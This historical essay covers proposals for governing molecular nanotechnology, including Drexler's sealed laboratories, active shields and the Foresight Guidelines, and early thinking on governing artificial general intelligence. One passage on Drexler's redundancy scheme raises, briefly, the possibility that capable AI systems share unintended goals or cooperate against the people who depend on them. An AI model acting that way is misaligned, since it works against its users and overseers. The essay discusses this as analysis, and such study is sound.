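# Nanotechnology governance proposals and early thinking about governing artificial general intelligence

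## Molecular nanotechnology, AGI and the circle that discussed both

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things in which microscopic machines put each molecule where a designer has chosen. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to the general public in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, a book about its benefits and dangers. Over the next two decades, a small group of engineers and futurists tried to work out how society should govern the technology, although nobody could yet build it. Some drafted voluntary rules for developers or designed machines that could not get out of control. Others wanted an international body to license the technology. Many of them also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and some of the earliest writing on how to govern AGI came from the same circle.

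### Assemblers, replicators and nanofactories

Drexler had proposed in a 1981 paper that engineers redesign proteins, which already serve as molecular machines in living cells, to hold reactive molecules in exact positions. Each generation of machines would help build a more capable one. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote the idea, traces the underlying notion to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 proposal for manoeuvring matter atom by atom.

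*Engines of Creation* presents the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds structures under programmed control, as the end point of molecular nanotechnology. A replicator is any system that can copy itself, such as a bacterium or an assembler that builds more assemblers. An autonomous replicator carries both the machinery and the instructions for copying itself and needs no outside controller.

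The scheme includes replication because one assembler handles only a minute amount of matter, and the easiest way to get enough assemblers is to let them build each other. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists the performance that Drexler calculated in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), including production equipment that doubles its own stock in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours). At that rate, given enough raw material and power, one kilogram of equipment would become about 400 kilograms in a day and 160 tonnes in two.

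The same arithmetic lies behind grey goo, the scenario in which escaped replicators consume the living world to make copies of themselves. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and destroy the biosphere within days. The image stuck and harmed his programme. According to the Foresight Institute, many scientists did not want to be blamed for a danger they thought impossible, or to be obliged to build medical marvels they did not know how to build.

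Drexler and others later concluded that swarms of free-moving assemblers were an inefficient way to manufacture anything. They came to favour the nanofactory, a self-contained appliance, perhaps the size of a microwave oven, in which fixed molecular machines turn purified chemicals into large products. A nanofactory could still make the parts for another nanofactory, but it could not escape and consume the natural environment. The应 main concern with this design is how people would use it, since an owner could design and produce weapons quickly from a very small industrial base. Open Philanthropy's reviewers also emphasised this risk, adding that someone would have to design grey goo deliberately and that they were unsure anyone could.

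Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing, means programmable production of large objects with atomic precision. Most of what is sold today as nanotechnology is something else. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, defines the field by size, as work on matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials show unusual properties. Carbon nanotubes fit that definition, but they are materials with fine structure and do not build anything. In *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, the philosopher George Khushf (2004) observed that US federal funding for nanotechnology reached $774 million in 2003, yet only one company, Zyvex, had the stated goal of making assemblers. Molecular manufacturing later lost what official support it had.

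Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. Umbrello and Baum acknowledged in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that the technology might not be feasible, and Open Philanthropy found no consensus that it could work and no generally accepted refutation. In 1996 Foresight offered a $250,000 prize for a working nanoscale robotic arm and computing device, and twenty years later nobody had won it.

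### Artificial general intelligence in the same conversation

An early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland for Foresight's 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. He did not require them to be conscious or to resemble a brain.

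Gubrud wrote about the risk of war. He supposed that replicating systems might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, so a country that started an hour after its rival would be outnumbered sixteen to one. Rivals would therefore feel pressure to start replicating first and perhaps to strike first. He then pointed out that a fully automated production system can, by definition, also make more of itself, though more slowly, so AGI would bring much the same instability even if assemblers never worked. Gubrud saw the two technologies as one security problem and wanted a single integrated international system to deal with it.

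The two technologies were also linked through engineering, because each was expected to help develop the other. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler counted on automated design software to produce molecular systems too complex for human designers. According to *Nanotech and AI*, a later post on the Foresight Institute's website, members had argued over which technology would come first since their first conference. Nanotechnology, in turn, was expected to provide powerful hardware for AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) cited Drexler's lower-bound design for a one-kilogram computer that performs 10^21 operations a second, and roughly estimated the human brain's capacity at 10^17. By those figures, one such machine would have the raw capacity of ten thousand brains, though raw capacity alone would not give it a mind.

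The Singularity Institute formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist. He thought a few simple precautions would prevent accidental runaway replication, and he worried much more about armies deliberately building nanotechnological weapons. He thought AI should be developed first, because a well-designed AI could help people survive those weapons, but nanotechnology would do little to help anyone design a safe AI. He described nanotechnology as the "deadline" for AI.

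Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose goals reliably lead it to benefit people and not harm them. The term covers any system advanced enough to make real-world plans, including one that has improved itself far past the human level. He therefore excluded solutions that depend on the AI staying limited in intelligence or believing something false, and he assumed, as a precaution, that nobody could restrain an AI by force. Drexler, by contrast, could suggest sealed laboratories for dangerous nanotechnology experiments.

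People who wanted this future called themselves singularitarians. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and works to that end. The "singularity" is the arrival of that intelligence and the upheaval it brings. Mark Plus had coined the word "singularitarian"; an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he asked Plus for ownership of it and then built activism into the definition. People who only expected a singularity did not qualify. The term also excluded those who wanted one just for themselves, because a singularitarian had to be willing to share whatever fate the rest of humanity met.

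### Three organisations and their shared members

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, to coincide with the book. The institute aimed to prepare society for the technologies Drexler described. In October 1989 it held its first research conference on nanotechnology in Palo Alto, California. It also ran small annual gatherings for its Senior Associates, members who had pledged five years of support.

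The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), followed in July 2000. Yudkowsky's earlier strategy document *The Plan to Singularity* gives this date in a note that also declares much of the document obsolete. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the third body, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), in 2002 as a think tank on the economic and political effects of molecular manufacturing. CRN called for a standing international body, above individual states, to administer the technology. Phoenix also wrote a paper with Drexler.

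Foresight had documented ties to the AI theorists. It opened its nanotechnology blog, Nanodot, in May 2000, and the first post announced a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", Yudkowsky's design for a machine that could rewrite its own source code. In April 2001 the Singularity Institute released a draft of the Friendly AI work for comment, with a notice on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Foresight also carried the news on its site, in a post titled *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*. In it, Yudkowsky is listed as a Senior Associate and invites readers to discuss the draft with him at the Foresight Gathering that weekend.

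The finished version came out in June 2001 and opened with two endorsements, one from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and one from Drexler. Drexler signed as chairman of the Foresight Institute and credited the Singularity Institute with starting to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future.

These connections are weak evidence of a shared view of policy. A Senior Associate was a committed supporter, not an employee, and Drexler's one-sentence endorsement shows only that he approved of the project. But the documents do show that the two groups knew of each other. Yudkowsky's glossary entry on nanotechnology links to the Foresight Guidelines, the voluntary rules for developers that Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had been drafting since 1999. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor explanation for any nanotechnology proposal he left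 out of his plans for AI.

Foresight was still linking the two fields in 2010, when it held a conference titled *Foresight 2010: the Synergy of Molecular Manufacturing and AGI*. Drexler later worked on AI risk at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, according to the EA Forum page *Eric Drexler*.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy brought the argument to a much larger audience. He was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had also spoken at Foresight's 1989 conference, where he told the audience that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues, and he later helped revise the Foresight Guidelines.

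In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) described how he had stopped worrying about nanotechnology in the 1990s because physicists persuaded him that it might not work. He changed his mind after the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him in 1998 that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility, and a physicist told him the next summer that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for a machine with human-level intelligence. He reread *Engines of Creation* and found some of Drexler's safeguards naive.

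Joy based his argument on a comparison with twentieth-century weapons. A nuclear bomb explodes only once, and building it requires rare materials and closely guarded information. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) require neither large facilities nor rare materials, and their products can copy themselves. Knowledge alone might therefore let a small group do enormous harm, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the earlier weapons in military laboratories.

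Joy considered and rejected both escape into space and defensive shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a system might attack the biosphere itself, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body, and that shields against robotics and genetic engineering would have similar faults. He thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant not developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

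Joy's precedents were the unilateral decision by the United States to give up biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993, which extended the ban on biological and chemical weapons to other countries. Relinquishing the new technologies would take inspection on an unprecedented scale, in companies and on computer networks as well as at physical sites. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so would harm them personally.

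The precedents are weaker than Joy's essay suggests. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Joy wrote that compliance is harder to check the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and he conceded that his three technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. By that reasoning, compliance would be hard to check for all three. He also did not specify which research should stop.

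Grouping the three together also hides a difference in how much self-replication matters. It explains most of what is frightening about grey goo or an engineered plague, but less of what is frightening about intelligent machines. Joy's own passages on those machines are largely about people who come to depend on machine decisions or who lose out to a more capable competitor. A rule against self-copying would not obviously prevent either.

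Foresight's members took up the choice almost at once. The agenda for Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* included the question of whether to embrace technological advances or relinquish them. The Singularity Institute opposed relinquishment the following year. Both groups could choose from narrower proposals that Drexler and his colleagues had been writing since 1986 for nanotechnology, which seemed to share AGI's speed and its capacity to set off an arms race. The historical question is which of those proposals carried over to AI, and why the others did not.

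## Drexler's 1986 proposals for governing dangerous technologies

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in their technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators. Drexler discussed replicators alongside advanced AI in two chapters of *Engines Of Creation*, one on "engines of destruction" and one on strategy. He was writing during the Cold War and saw the Soviet Union as the rival. He addressed his advice to the "leading force", the organisation that built assemblers first, which he expected a government or group of governments to control.

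Drexler expected a period when people could build dangerous replicators and nobody could stop them, however well anyone had prepared. This is because a dangerous replicator is much simpler to design than a system that can stop one, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, and the defences would also need parts that only assemblers can make. He designed most of his proposals to get the world through that period, and the last, the active shield, to end it.

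### The case against bans

Drexler considered the obvious alternative of stopping the research. He quickly dismissed the idea of individual researchers holding back, since others would carry on the work, and discussed bans at greater length.

Drexler argued that a local ban would amount to disarming with no means of resistance left. A protest movement can stop research only where the public holds power, which in 1986 meant mainly the democracies. Work would continue elsewhere, so a successful movement would hand the lead to a more repressive state, which nobody could then resist. Drexler thought there was a reasonable case for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because a nuclear arsenal can destroy a country but cannot occupy or govern it. Replicators and AI could do both, so an aggressor could use them to seize or exterminate a population whether it fought back or practised non-violence.

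Drexler thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising but still almost impossible. A treaty has to define what it forbids. This is fairly easy for nuclear weapons, which require particular isotopes of rare metals. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology by small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military or economic gains, so negotiators would find no natural place to stop. A treaty also needs inspectors who can detect violations. Reactors and missiles are large enough for inspection to limit the size of a secret arsenal, but replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. Even a small violation could be decisive, because one hidden laboratory, or eventually one hacker in a basement, might make the breakthrough the treaty was meant to prevent.

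Drexler thought enforcing a ban by war would be even worse. One power would have to conquer and occupy rivals armed with nuclear weapons, then give up its own research and monitor the whole world permanently. If it missed anything, the technology would emerge in a world that had developed no defences against it.

These arguments are strongest against a permanent ban. Drexler wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay", and his premises are compatible with a pause by a country that is well ahead, as he believed the democracies were. He also conceded that two governments could verify an agreement if each let the other's experts inspect its laboratories constantly, though this would require a relationship as close as full cooperation. Hidden private laboratories would be harder to monitor.

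*Unbounding the Future*, the 1991 book that Drexler wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, turned the argument into a story. In its chapter *Policy and Prospects*, the industrial democracies outlaw nanotechnology after researchers have already published methods for building primitive assemblers. The laws stop only the open work. Governments that distrust each other start secret programmes, extremists start their own, and disaster eventually comes from beyond democratic control. The chapter's precedent is the atomic bomb, which spread from one country to two in 49 months and to three more in the next fifteen years. Assemblers could spread faster because they would not require large quantities of exotic material, as the bomb did.

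### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

Drexler thought accidents were the easier problem. Simple replicators would be neither intelligent nor designed to escape, so several walls, or a laboratory in space, would contain them. Engineers could also make them stop after a fixed number of copies, an approach that later designers developed into detailed rules. Theft and misuse worried him more, because safeguards against them would have to defeat intelligent opponents. He proposed offering people most of what they wanted from assemblers in a restricted form, so that they would have less reason to steal the unrestricted kind or develop their own.

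A limited assembler makes only the products its builders programmed it to make. It copies itself a fixed number of times or not at all, and nobody can reprogram it without special tools that only other assemblers can make. People could use such machines to produce houses, cars and computers cheaply. None of the machines would make a nuclear weapon unless someone had programmed it to do so.

Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely. Drexler imagined a sealed assembler laboratory for them, a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer and lets out information but no objects. The user moves a simulated arm on the screen with a joystick, and an assembler arm inside the device makes the same movements with real molecules. The workspace is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. The layers around it, from the inside out, are sensors,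 a small shell, a demolition charge the size of a peppercorn, thermal insulation, a thick shell of diamond composite and more sensors. If anyone breaks through, the sensors set off the charge, which burns everything in the workspace while the diamond shell contains the pressure.

An inventor would develop a product in the sealed laboratory, and the public would review its safety before anyone programmed limited assemblers to make it. Drexler also suggested that the leading force destroy the records of how it had built the first assemblers, to slow rivals down. He admitted that these measures would only delay independent development. Stopping it permanently would take policing on a totalitarian scale, which he considered roughly as dangerous as the development itself.

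The scheme's weak point is the information that leaves the laboratory. Drexler wanted people to be free to test even voracious replicators there, and anyone who did so would come away with a working design. The design would stay harmless only as long as that person could not get an unrestricted assembler. The scheme fits AI less well because the dangerous product of AI research is software, which is itself information.

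### Making AI trustworthy

For AI, Drexler relied mainly on redundancy and diversity of design. Redundancy means having more parts than the job needs, so the system still works when one fails. Diversity means building the parts differently, so a single mistake does not disable all of them. He expected AI systems to make errors, much as human vision suffers from illusions, but thought other parts of the system would catch most of these errors. Some parts would propose actions and others would reject the bad ones, sometimes on ethical grounds, a role he compared to that of a conscience.

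Drexler also described an alternative that need not resemble a mind, an "Agora" in which many simple programs would sell services to one another, some suggesting design changes and others analysing them. Different people would write the programs and run them on different machines, so it would be hard for any one group to seize the whole system. Drexler saw the same principle in constitutional checks and balances, and he expected people to apply it by using AI systems to check one another.

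People would still have to decide whether a particular system deserved their trust. Drexler proposed handling such disputes with a "fact forum", a public procedure that borrows from courts and scientific journals. Each side lists what it regards as the key facts in order of importance, and a referee then leads both sides through argument and cross-examination to find what they can agree on. He also intended the procedure for judging the safety of replicators and shields.

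Redundancy works best when parts fail independently. It helps much less if capable systems share a goal that their makers did not intend, or gain by cooperating against the people who depend on them. Drexler thought AI could be trustworthy "at least by human standards", partly because machines that think a million times faster than people would have more time for second thoughts. But extra time helps only if the machine already has the right aims, and the Singularity Institute later focused mainly on those aims.

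### The leading coalition and the race it might start

All of these measures assume that a cautious group builds assemblers first. Drexler considered several ways for the great powers to handle the technology before settling on one in which cooperating democracies hold the lead.

Drexler argued that a secret crash programme would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret, and that Soviet leaders who learned of it might attack while they still could. A balance of power had kept some peace for four decades, but only because a country could fall several years behind in technology and still remain roughly equal. With swift replicators or advanced AI, a lag of a single day could be fatal. He took joint development with the Soviet Union more seriously. The two countries had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s, their engineers shared a technical language, and joint projects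 would employ people who lost their jobs to arms control. But even equal partners might end up in a standoff where each would be safer if it attacked first.

Drexler's remaining option was for the democracies to hold a lead. The lead had to be comfortable, because people who feared losing the race might panic. The democracies would work as openly as they could, invite the Soviets to take part, and avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. They would also make the goals of the institutions in charge hard enough to change that even opponents might have some confidence in those institutions.

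The most serious objection is that this strategy invites a race. Drexler expected the leading force to gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage", and he thought the leader would probably use it to stop opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt. A Soviet planner who read both chapters would have found both a promise not to threaten other governments and a forecast that the leader would keep the decisive technology from them. The planner would then have had good reason to speed up or strike early, and each Soviet gain would have shrunk the lead that allowed the democracies to be careful. The pressure to start replicating first, which Gubrud later described, would have made this worse. Drexler answered that opponents would "presumably see no advantage in attacking" democracies that were strong and did not threaten them. Such a stance may deter an attack,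 but it gives a rival no reason to stop racing.

By 1991 the Eastern bloc had broken up, and *Policy and Prospects* shows how a race could begin among allies. In one scenario an isolated Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret, but this hardly delays anyone. A French laboratory soon succeeds by a different route, and the United States follows a year later with Department of Defense money. No great power is particularly hostile, but military planners have to consider other countries' capabilities as well as their intentions. The more they study the technology, the more ways they find for the leader to disarm everyone else in a first strike. Defences look possible in principle, "but not in time". When the scenario ends, neither the negotiators nor the weapons developers are ahead.

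A more hopeful scenario starts from better relations. Researchers publish openly, and their colleagues in classified programmes fall behind because secrecy slows the exchange of ideas. The officials who take nanotechnology most seriously expect it to relieve shortages of resources, so they see less reason for conflict and look for cooperative solutions. Together, the industrial democracies hold a decisive lead. They use export controls developed in the Cold War to keep critical technology from dictators, and they routinely inspect each other's work through joint research.

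The chapter ends with a call for broad international cooperation and regulation. It describes a successful coalition better than it explains how to form one, and states outside the coalition would have much the same motive to race as the Soviets. Drexler and his co-authors acknowledged their doubts in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, another chapter of the 1991 book. They gave "a clear yes" to the question of whether people of goodwill could use nanotechnology safely, but only "an apprehensive maybe" to whether the world could keep the peace.

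Others in the same circle took the argument for keeping the lead much further. In a September 1999 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that once Zyvex had nanotechnology, he would favour the company conquering the world immediately to prevent anyone else from getting it. Another member answered that people with such plans scared him more than anything else about the future. Even Joy moved towards a milder version of the argument. In December 2003, according to Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today*, he told *Wired* that these technologies would not stop themselves and that it was necessary to "give the good guys a head start".

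### Active shields

Drexler wanted the leader to use its head start to build active shields, his term for any automated defence that protects without threatening. Against replicators, the shield would be an immune system made of nanomachines, an idea Joy later criticised.

Drexler proposed that engineers, hackers, hobbyists and automated design systems develop the shields by pitting attacking and defending devices against each other inside sealed laboratories. His model was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had evolved successful fleets for a naval war game. The most promising shields would undergo trials in Earthlike environments in space. The leading force would then have to deploy them before hostile groups could build replicators.

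Drexler was optimistic about the shield partly because of biology. Living things have maintained molecular defences against viruses and bacteria through a billion years of competition, though with many failures, and a defender on home ground has prepared positions and allies. His other reasons depended on the leading force. If it kept opponents from catching up, the shield would face only what an attacker could gather in secret. If the force's automated engineering systems also worked a million times faster than human engineers, they would give the shield a million years' worth of design in one year. The shield therefore required both a lasting lead and very capable AI. Drexler thought the outcome of an open arms race between two powers with assemblers would be hard to predict.

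Drexler hoped that other countries would not mistake a shield for a weapon. His example was a system in space that fires only at massive flights of missiles, cannot tell which side launched them and takes no daily orders from any general. Foreign inspectors could examine the key designs and production steps to confirm these limits.

Joy feared that a shield would attack the biosphere. He also told Walker, an interviewer, that defence has to be perfect, since an immune system must deal with unknown viruses as well as known ones, and he thought this impossible. A novelist writing for Nanotechnology Now (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal", though he admitted struggling to find an alternative.

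Robert Freitas had already offered a technical reply in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), which was to use nanorobots that cannot copy themselves as defenders. One of his cases is "gray dust", airborne replicators that live on sunlight and atmospheric carbon. He estimated that they could block out the sun in two days, and that observers who first noticed them at 1 per cent of full cover would have about three and a half hours before the cover was complete. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of defending nanorobots from each of a million sites, about one per town, to spread a net of extremely fine fibres across the whole Earth and filter the atmosphere in roughly 24 hours. They could start late and still catch up, because the dust stops growing exponentially once it has blocked the light it lives on.

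Because these defenders cannot reproduce, they cannot spread like an infection, which answers the worst version of the autoimmune worry. They could still do damage. Freitas noted that insects and birds would need special handling as the net passed, and someone would have to stock the million sites in advance. His net also deals with a threat he had specified himself, while Joy was worried about designs that nobody had foreseen. Freitas and Merkle report that in late 2000 Joy called such a defence "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

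Freitas and Merkle replied that relinquishment would be even more dangerous. They expected any attempt to block the research to fail and to hold back responsible groups more than others, leaving no defence against attackers. They quoted the legal scholar Glenn Reynolds, who pointed out that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later fell on London. This single episode is weak evidence, since many factors besides that law determined which country built the missiles. The argument is also a stronger reason to research a shield than to believe that anyone could safely switch one on.

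By then Drexler had changed his emphasis. In a 2004 paper that Freitas and Merkle quote, he and Phoenix set aside free-moving replicators in favour of nanofactories and saw weapons and military competition as the main danger. That made a shield against grey goo less urgent, but the democracies would still need a way to lead without provoking a race.

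## Self-regulation by developers: the Foresight Guidelines

Drexler addressed his 1986 advice to whichever government developed assemblers first. In 1999 he and eleven others drafted rules for the engineers and companies developing the technology, who could adopt them without waiting for any government. This is self-regulation, in which the members of a field write its rules and hold each other to them. Someone who breaks a rule may lose reputation, funding or customers, but commits no offence unless the conduct is also illegal. A law binds everyone in a country whether or not they agree with it, and courts enforce it. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a state usually has to pass its own laws before the treaty affects a private laboratory.

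The Foresight Guidelines relied mainly on self-regulation, although some provisions needed courts or governments. The Foresight Institute argued that if developers did not adopt sensible controls themselves, outsiders might impose "reflexive, or poorly informed" ones.

### From Monterey to version 6

Foresight's members had discussed such rules for more than a decade when the institute and its research partner, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The twelve participants were Drexler, Peterson, Ralph Merkle, Neil Jacobstein, Glenn Reynolds, Philippe Van Nedervelde, Pat Parker, Ed Niehaus, Mark Miller, Tanya Jones, Greg Burch and James Bennett. Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, later said they came from the scientific, defence, environmental and legal communities. His article, *Nanotechnology and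 Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003), is the fullest legal defence of their approach.

The group planned to revise the draft among themselves, discuss it at Foresight meetings during 1999 and then post it online. They wanted research funders to adopt it. Merkle attached a draft to his testimony to Congress that June, but the participants were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay came out in April 2000. In May, Jacobstein led a workshop session on version 3.6 and invited Joy, who suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. Foresight released version 3.7 on 14 June. In the press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the institute called it the first public version and said the full development of nanotechnology was "still decades away".

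Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, became the main author of the later versions. For version 4, in 2004, he turned the rules into three scorecards, an idea he took from industrial quality-control programmes. Professionals, companies and governments would rate themselves from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance) on each item, for a maximum of 40, 40 and 55 points respectively. The Foresight Institute said that precise scoring was not yet necessary, and that the scorecards were a step from loose recommendations towards something an organisation could check itself against. Because the scores were self-assigned, a high one would mainly show that an organisation had a good opinion of its own conduct.

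In 2000 the drafters had set conditions for building replicators safely. By 2004 Drexler and Phoenix had argued that factories did not need free-standing replicators, so the new cards in Version 4 told developers to avoid self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances. Version 4 kept the technical conditions as a fallback.

Draft version 6 followed in April 2006, after Joy, Gubrud, Kurzweil, Phoenix and others had commented on earlier drafts. In that version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that the text had to satisfy several communities with competing concerns, and that few of the people involved were likely to agree with all of it.

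### Rewards for joining and costs for refusing

The Foresight Guidelines distinguished the products of molecular manufacturing from the means of developing it. Anyone should be able to buy the products, unless access to a particular one threatened global security. The development capability would go, "whenever possible", only to responsible actors who had agreed to use the Guidelines. Drexler had made a similar distinction in 1986 and relied on sealed laboratories to enforce it. The 1999 Guidelines relied more on judgements about people, so somebody would have to decide who was responsible. Jacobstein conceded in 2006 that reaching international agreement on that presented "obvious difficulties".

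Governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow the rules would face a competitive disadvantage. In version 3.7 this meant poorer access to intellectual property, technology and markets. Foresight's 2004 list was longer and included research funding, designs, software, hardware and partnerships. Exclusion works only while members own something that outsiders need. It would put the most pressure on a small company that licenses its tools from members and the least on a state with its own laboratories, which was the sort of developer Drexler had worried about. It would stop working if those who refused took the technical lead.

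Under the Foresight Guidelines, anyone who misused the technology, by accident or on purpose, would face legal liability and in some cases criminal prosecution. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful. But a court can collect only from a defendant it can identify, and only as much as the defendant has. To help with identification, the guidelines call for replicating systems to be traceable and generate audit trails. They have no comparable provision for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

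Insurance was meant to reward caution earlier. The drafters proposed insurance discounts for organisations that certified their compliance with the Guidelines. They also listed insurance requirements, which Joy had suggested, among the ways of enforcing later versions. The requirement would matter more, because a discount is worth nothing to a developer who buys no insurance. Insurers would also have had trouble setting a premium for a technology with no accident record. Foresight's 2004 version made some progress on this problem. It tied the use of advanced forms of the technology to open access for third-party inspectors, with protection for trade secrets, and an inspector's report would give an insurer better evidence than a company's own scorecard.

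Other ideas for enforcement included laboratory certification, peer pressure through professional societies, and stiff legal and economic penalties. The drafters expected enforcement to be imperfect but thought inspections at unpredictable times, followed by swift and predictable consequences, might deter most violations. They also counted on researchers' consciences, suggesting that "moral repugnance" may have held back biological weapons even though these are relatively easy to make.

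In the 2004 version, the scorecard for governments includes the insurance discounts, the liability rules, the restricted distribution and the penalties for those who refuse to comply. Developers could write the rules and promise to follow them, but most of the sanctions depended on governments.

### The recombinant DNA precedent

The drafters' evidence that a profession could regulate itself came from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Reynolds recounts that the biochemist Paul Berg was planning work with tumour viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but agreed to wait because some colleagues feared it might create an infectious cancer. More than 100 scientists discussed the risks at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1973. Leading researchers then published a letter calling for a moratorium on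 experiments that might produce deadly bacteria or viruses. Scientists generally observed it until they worked out detailed guidelines at a second Asilomar conference in 1975.

In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned these guidelines into official rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated. Private companies did not have to follow the rules, but many submitted their experiments for outside review anyway, and standard licensing agreements came to require compliance. This voluntary compliance is the part of the history that best supports Foresight's case for self-regulation.

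The rest of the precedent fits less well because Foresight had no comparable research budget. The NIH could require compliance from anyone it funded, and its rules had become the accepted standard by the time companies chose to follow them. James Von Ehr, the chief executive of Zyvex, seems to have recognized this problem. In the June 2000 press release, he urged grant-making agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before they funded advanced nanotechnology.

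It is also unclear how much danger the NIH rules averted. The feared epidemics never came, but Reynolds reports that they turned out not to have been a real threat. If so, their absence is weak evidence of how well the same rules would have worked for a technology that could do catastrophic harm. The biologists were also trying to prevent accidents, which their colleagues wanted to avoid, whereas Reynolds thought the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse.

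Timing was another difference. James Lewis, who worked with Foresight, compared the two cases in a talk published as *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009). In 1975, biologists already had a working technique and needed to show that they could use it safely and be trusted to regulate themselves. Self-replicating nanotechnology was still a proposal, decades away and doubted by most scientists. Lewis pointed out that none of the next decade's basic work depended on having rules to stop replicators escaping. He favoured exploring an Asilomar-style conference once such machines were imminent.

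Lewis also thought that the emphasis on replication drew attention away from more important problems. He argued that when an intelligence controls the replicating system, the relevant question is how that intelligence behaves, which low-level controls on the copying machinery do not address. He quoted the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, who complained in 2006 that nearly half of the Guidelines dealt with self-replication, even though they treated it as unnecessary and uneconomic. Rothblatt wanted a treaty organisation to hold the exclusive right to produce replicators.

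The drafters cited the NIH rules to show that advance preparation was possible, but did not claim that the two cases matched closely. They compared the difference between living organisms and molecular machines to that between a sparrow and a 747. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, found the Guidelines "a bit too cautious" but saw little harm in that, because nanotechnologists could relax them later as the biologists had relaxed theirs. That is a fair reply if the early rules err on the side of caution, but it doesn't help if the first serious failure leaves no chance to revise them.

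### The argument from the 99.99 per cent ban

The Monterey participants declined to endorse any treaty. They feared that adding molecular nanotechnology to the existing weapons treaties would leave the United States and other countries that keep their agreements at an economic and military disadvantage. They also expected people to ignore rules that seemed too restrictive. But they acknowledged reasonable arguments on both sides, so they took no collective position for or against treaties.

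The best-known argument in the Foresight Guidelines is that a ban that was 100 per cent effective could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but one that was 99.99 per cent effective would result in development and deployment by the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. Reynolds made the same argument with a figure of 99.999 per cent, adding that rogue states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology and everyone else would lack the means to respond.

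It is not clear what the 99.99 per cent figure measures. If it measures laboratories, and 10,000 of them could do the work, the ban leaves one. That laboratory would have to finish, alone and in secret, a project that Foresight expected to take the whole open field decades. If the figure measures total effort, the evaders look even weaker, since work that would take the full field ten years would take 0.01 per cent of it 100,000 years at the same productivity. Real research does not scale like this, because tools get cheaper, neighbouring fields publish useful results, and the evaders might include a rich state with excellent scientists. But in that case the danger depends on who the evaders are, and a figure for overall compliance is a poor guide to that.

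Self-replication makes the argument stronger than it would be for most weapons. A small chemical weapons programme produces a small stock of chemicals, but a small programme that built one working replicator could soon have any number of them. A single success might therefore be enough, though the evaders would still have to build that first replicator.

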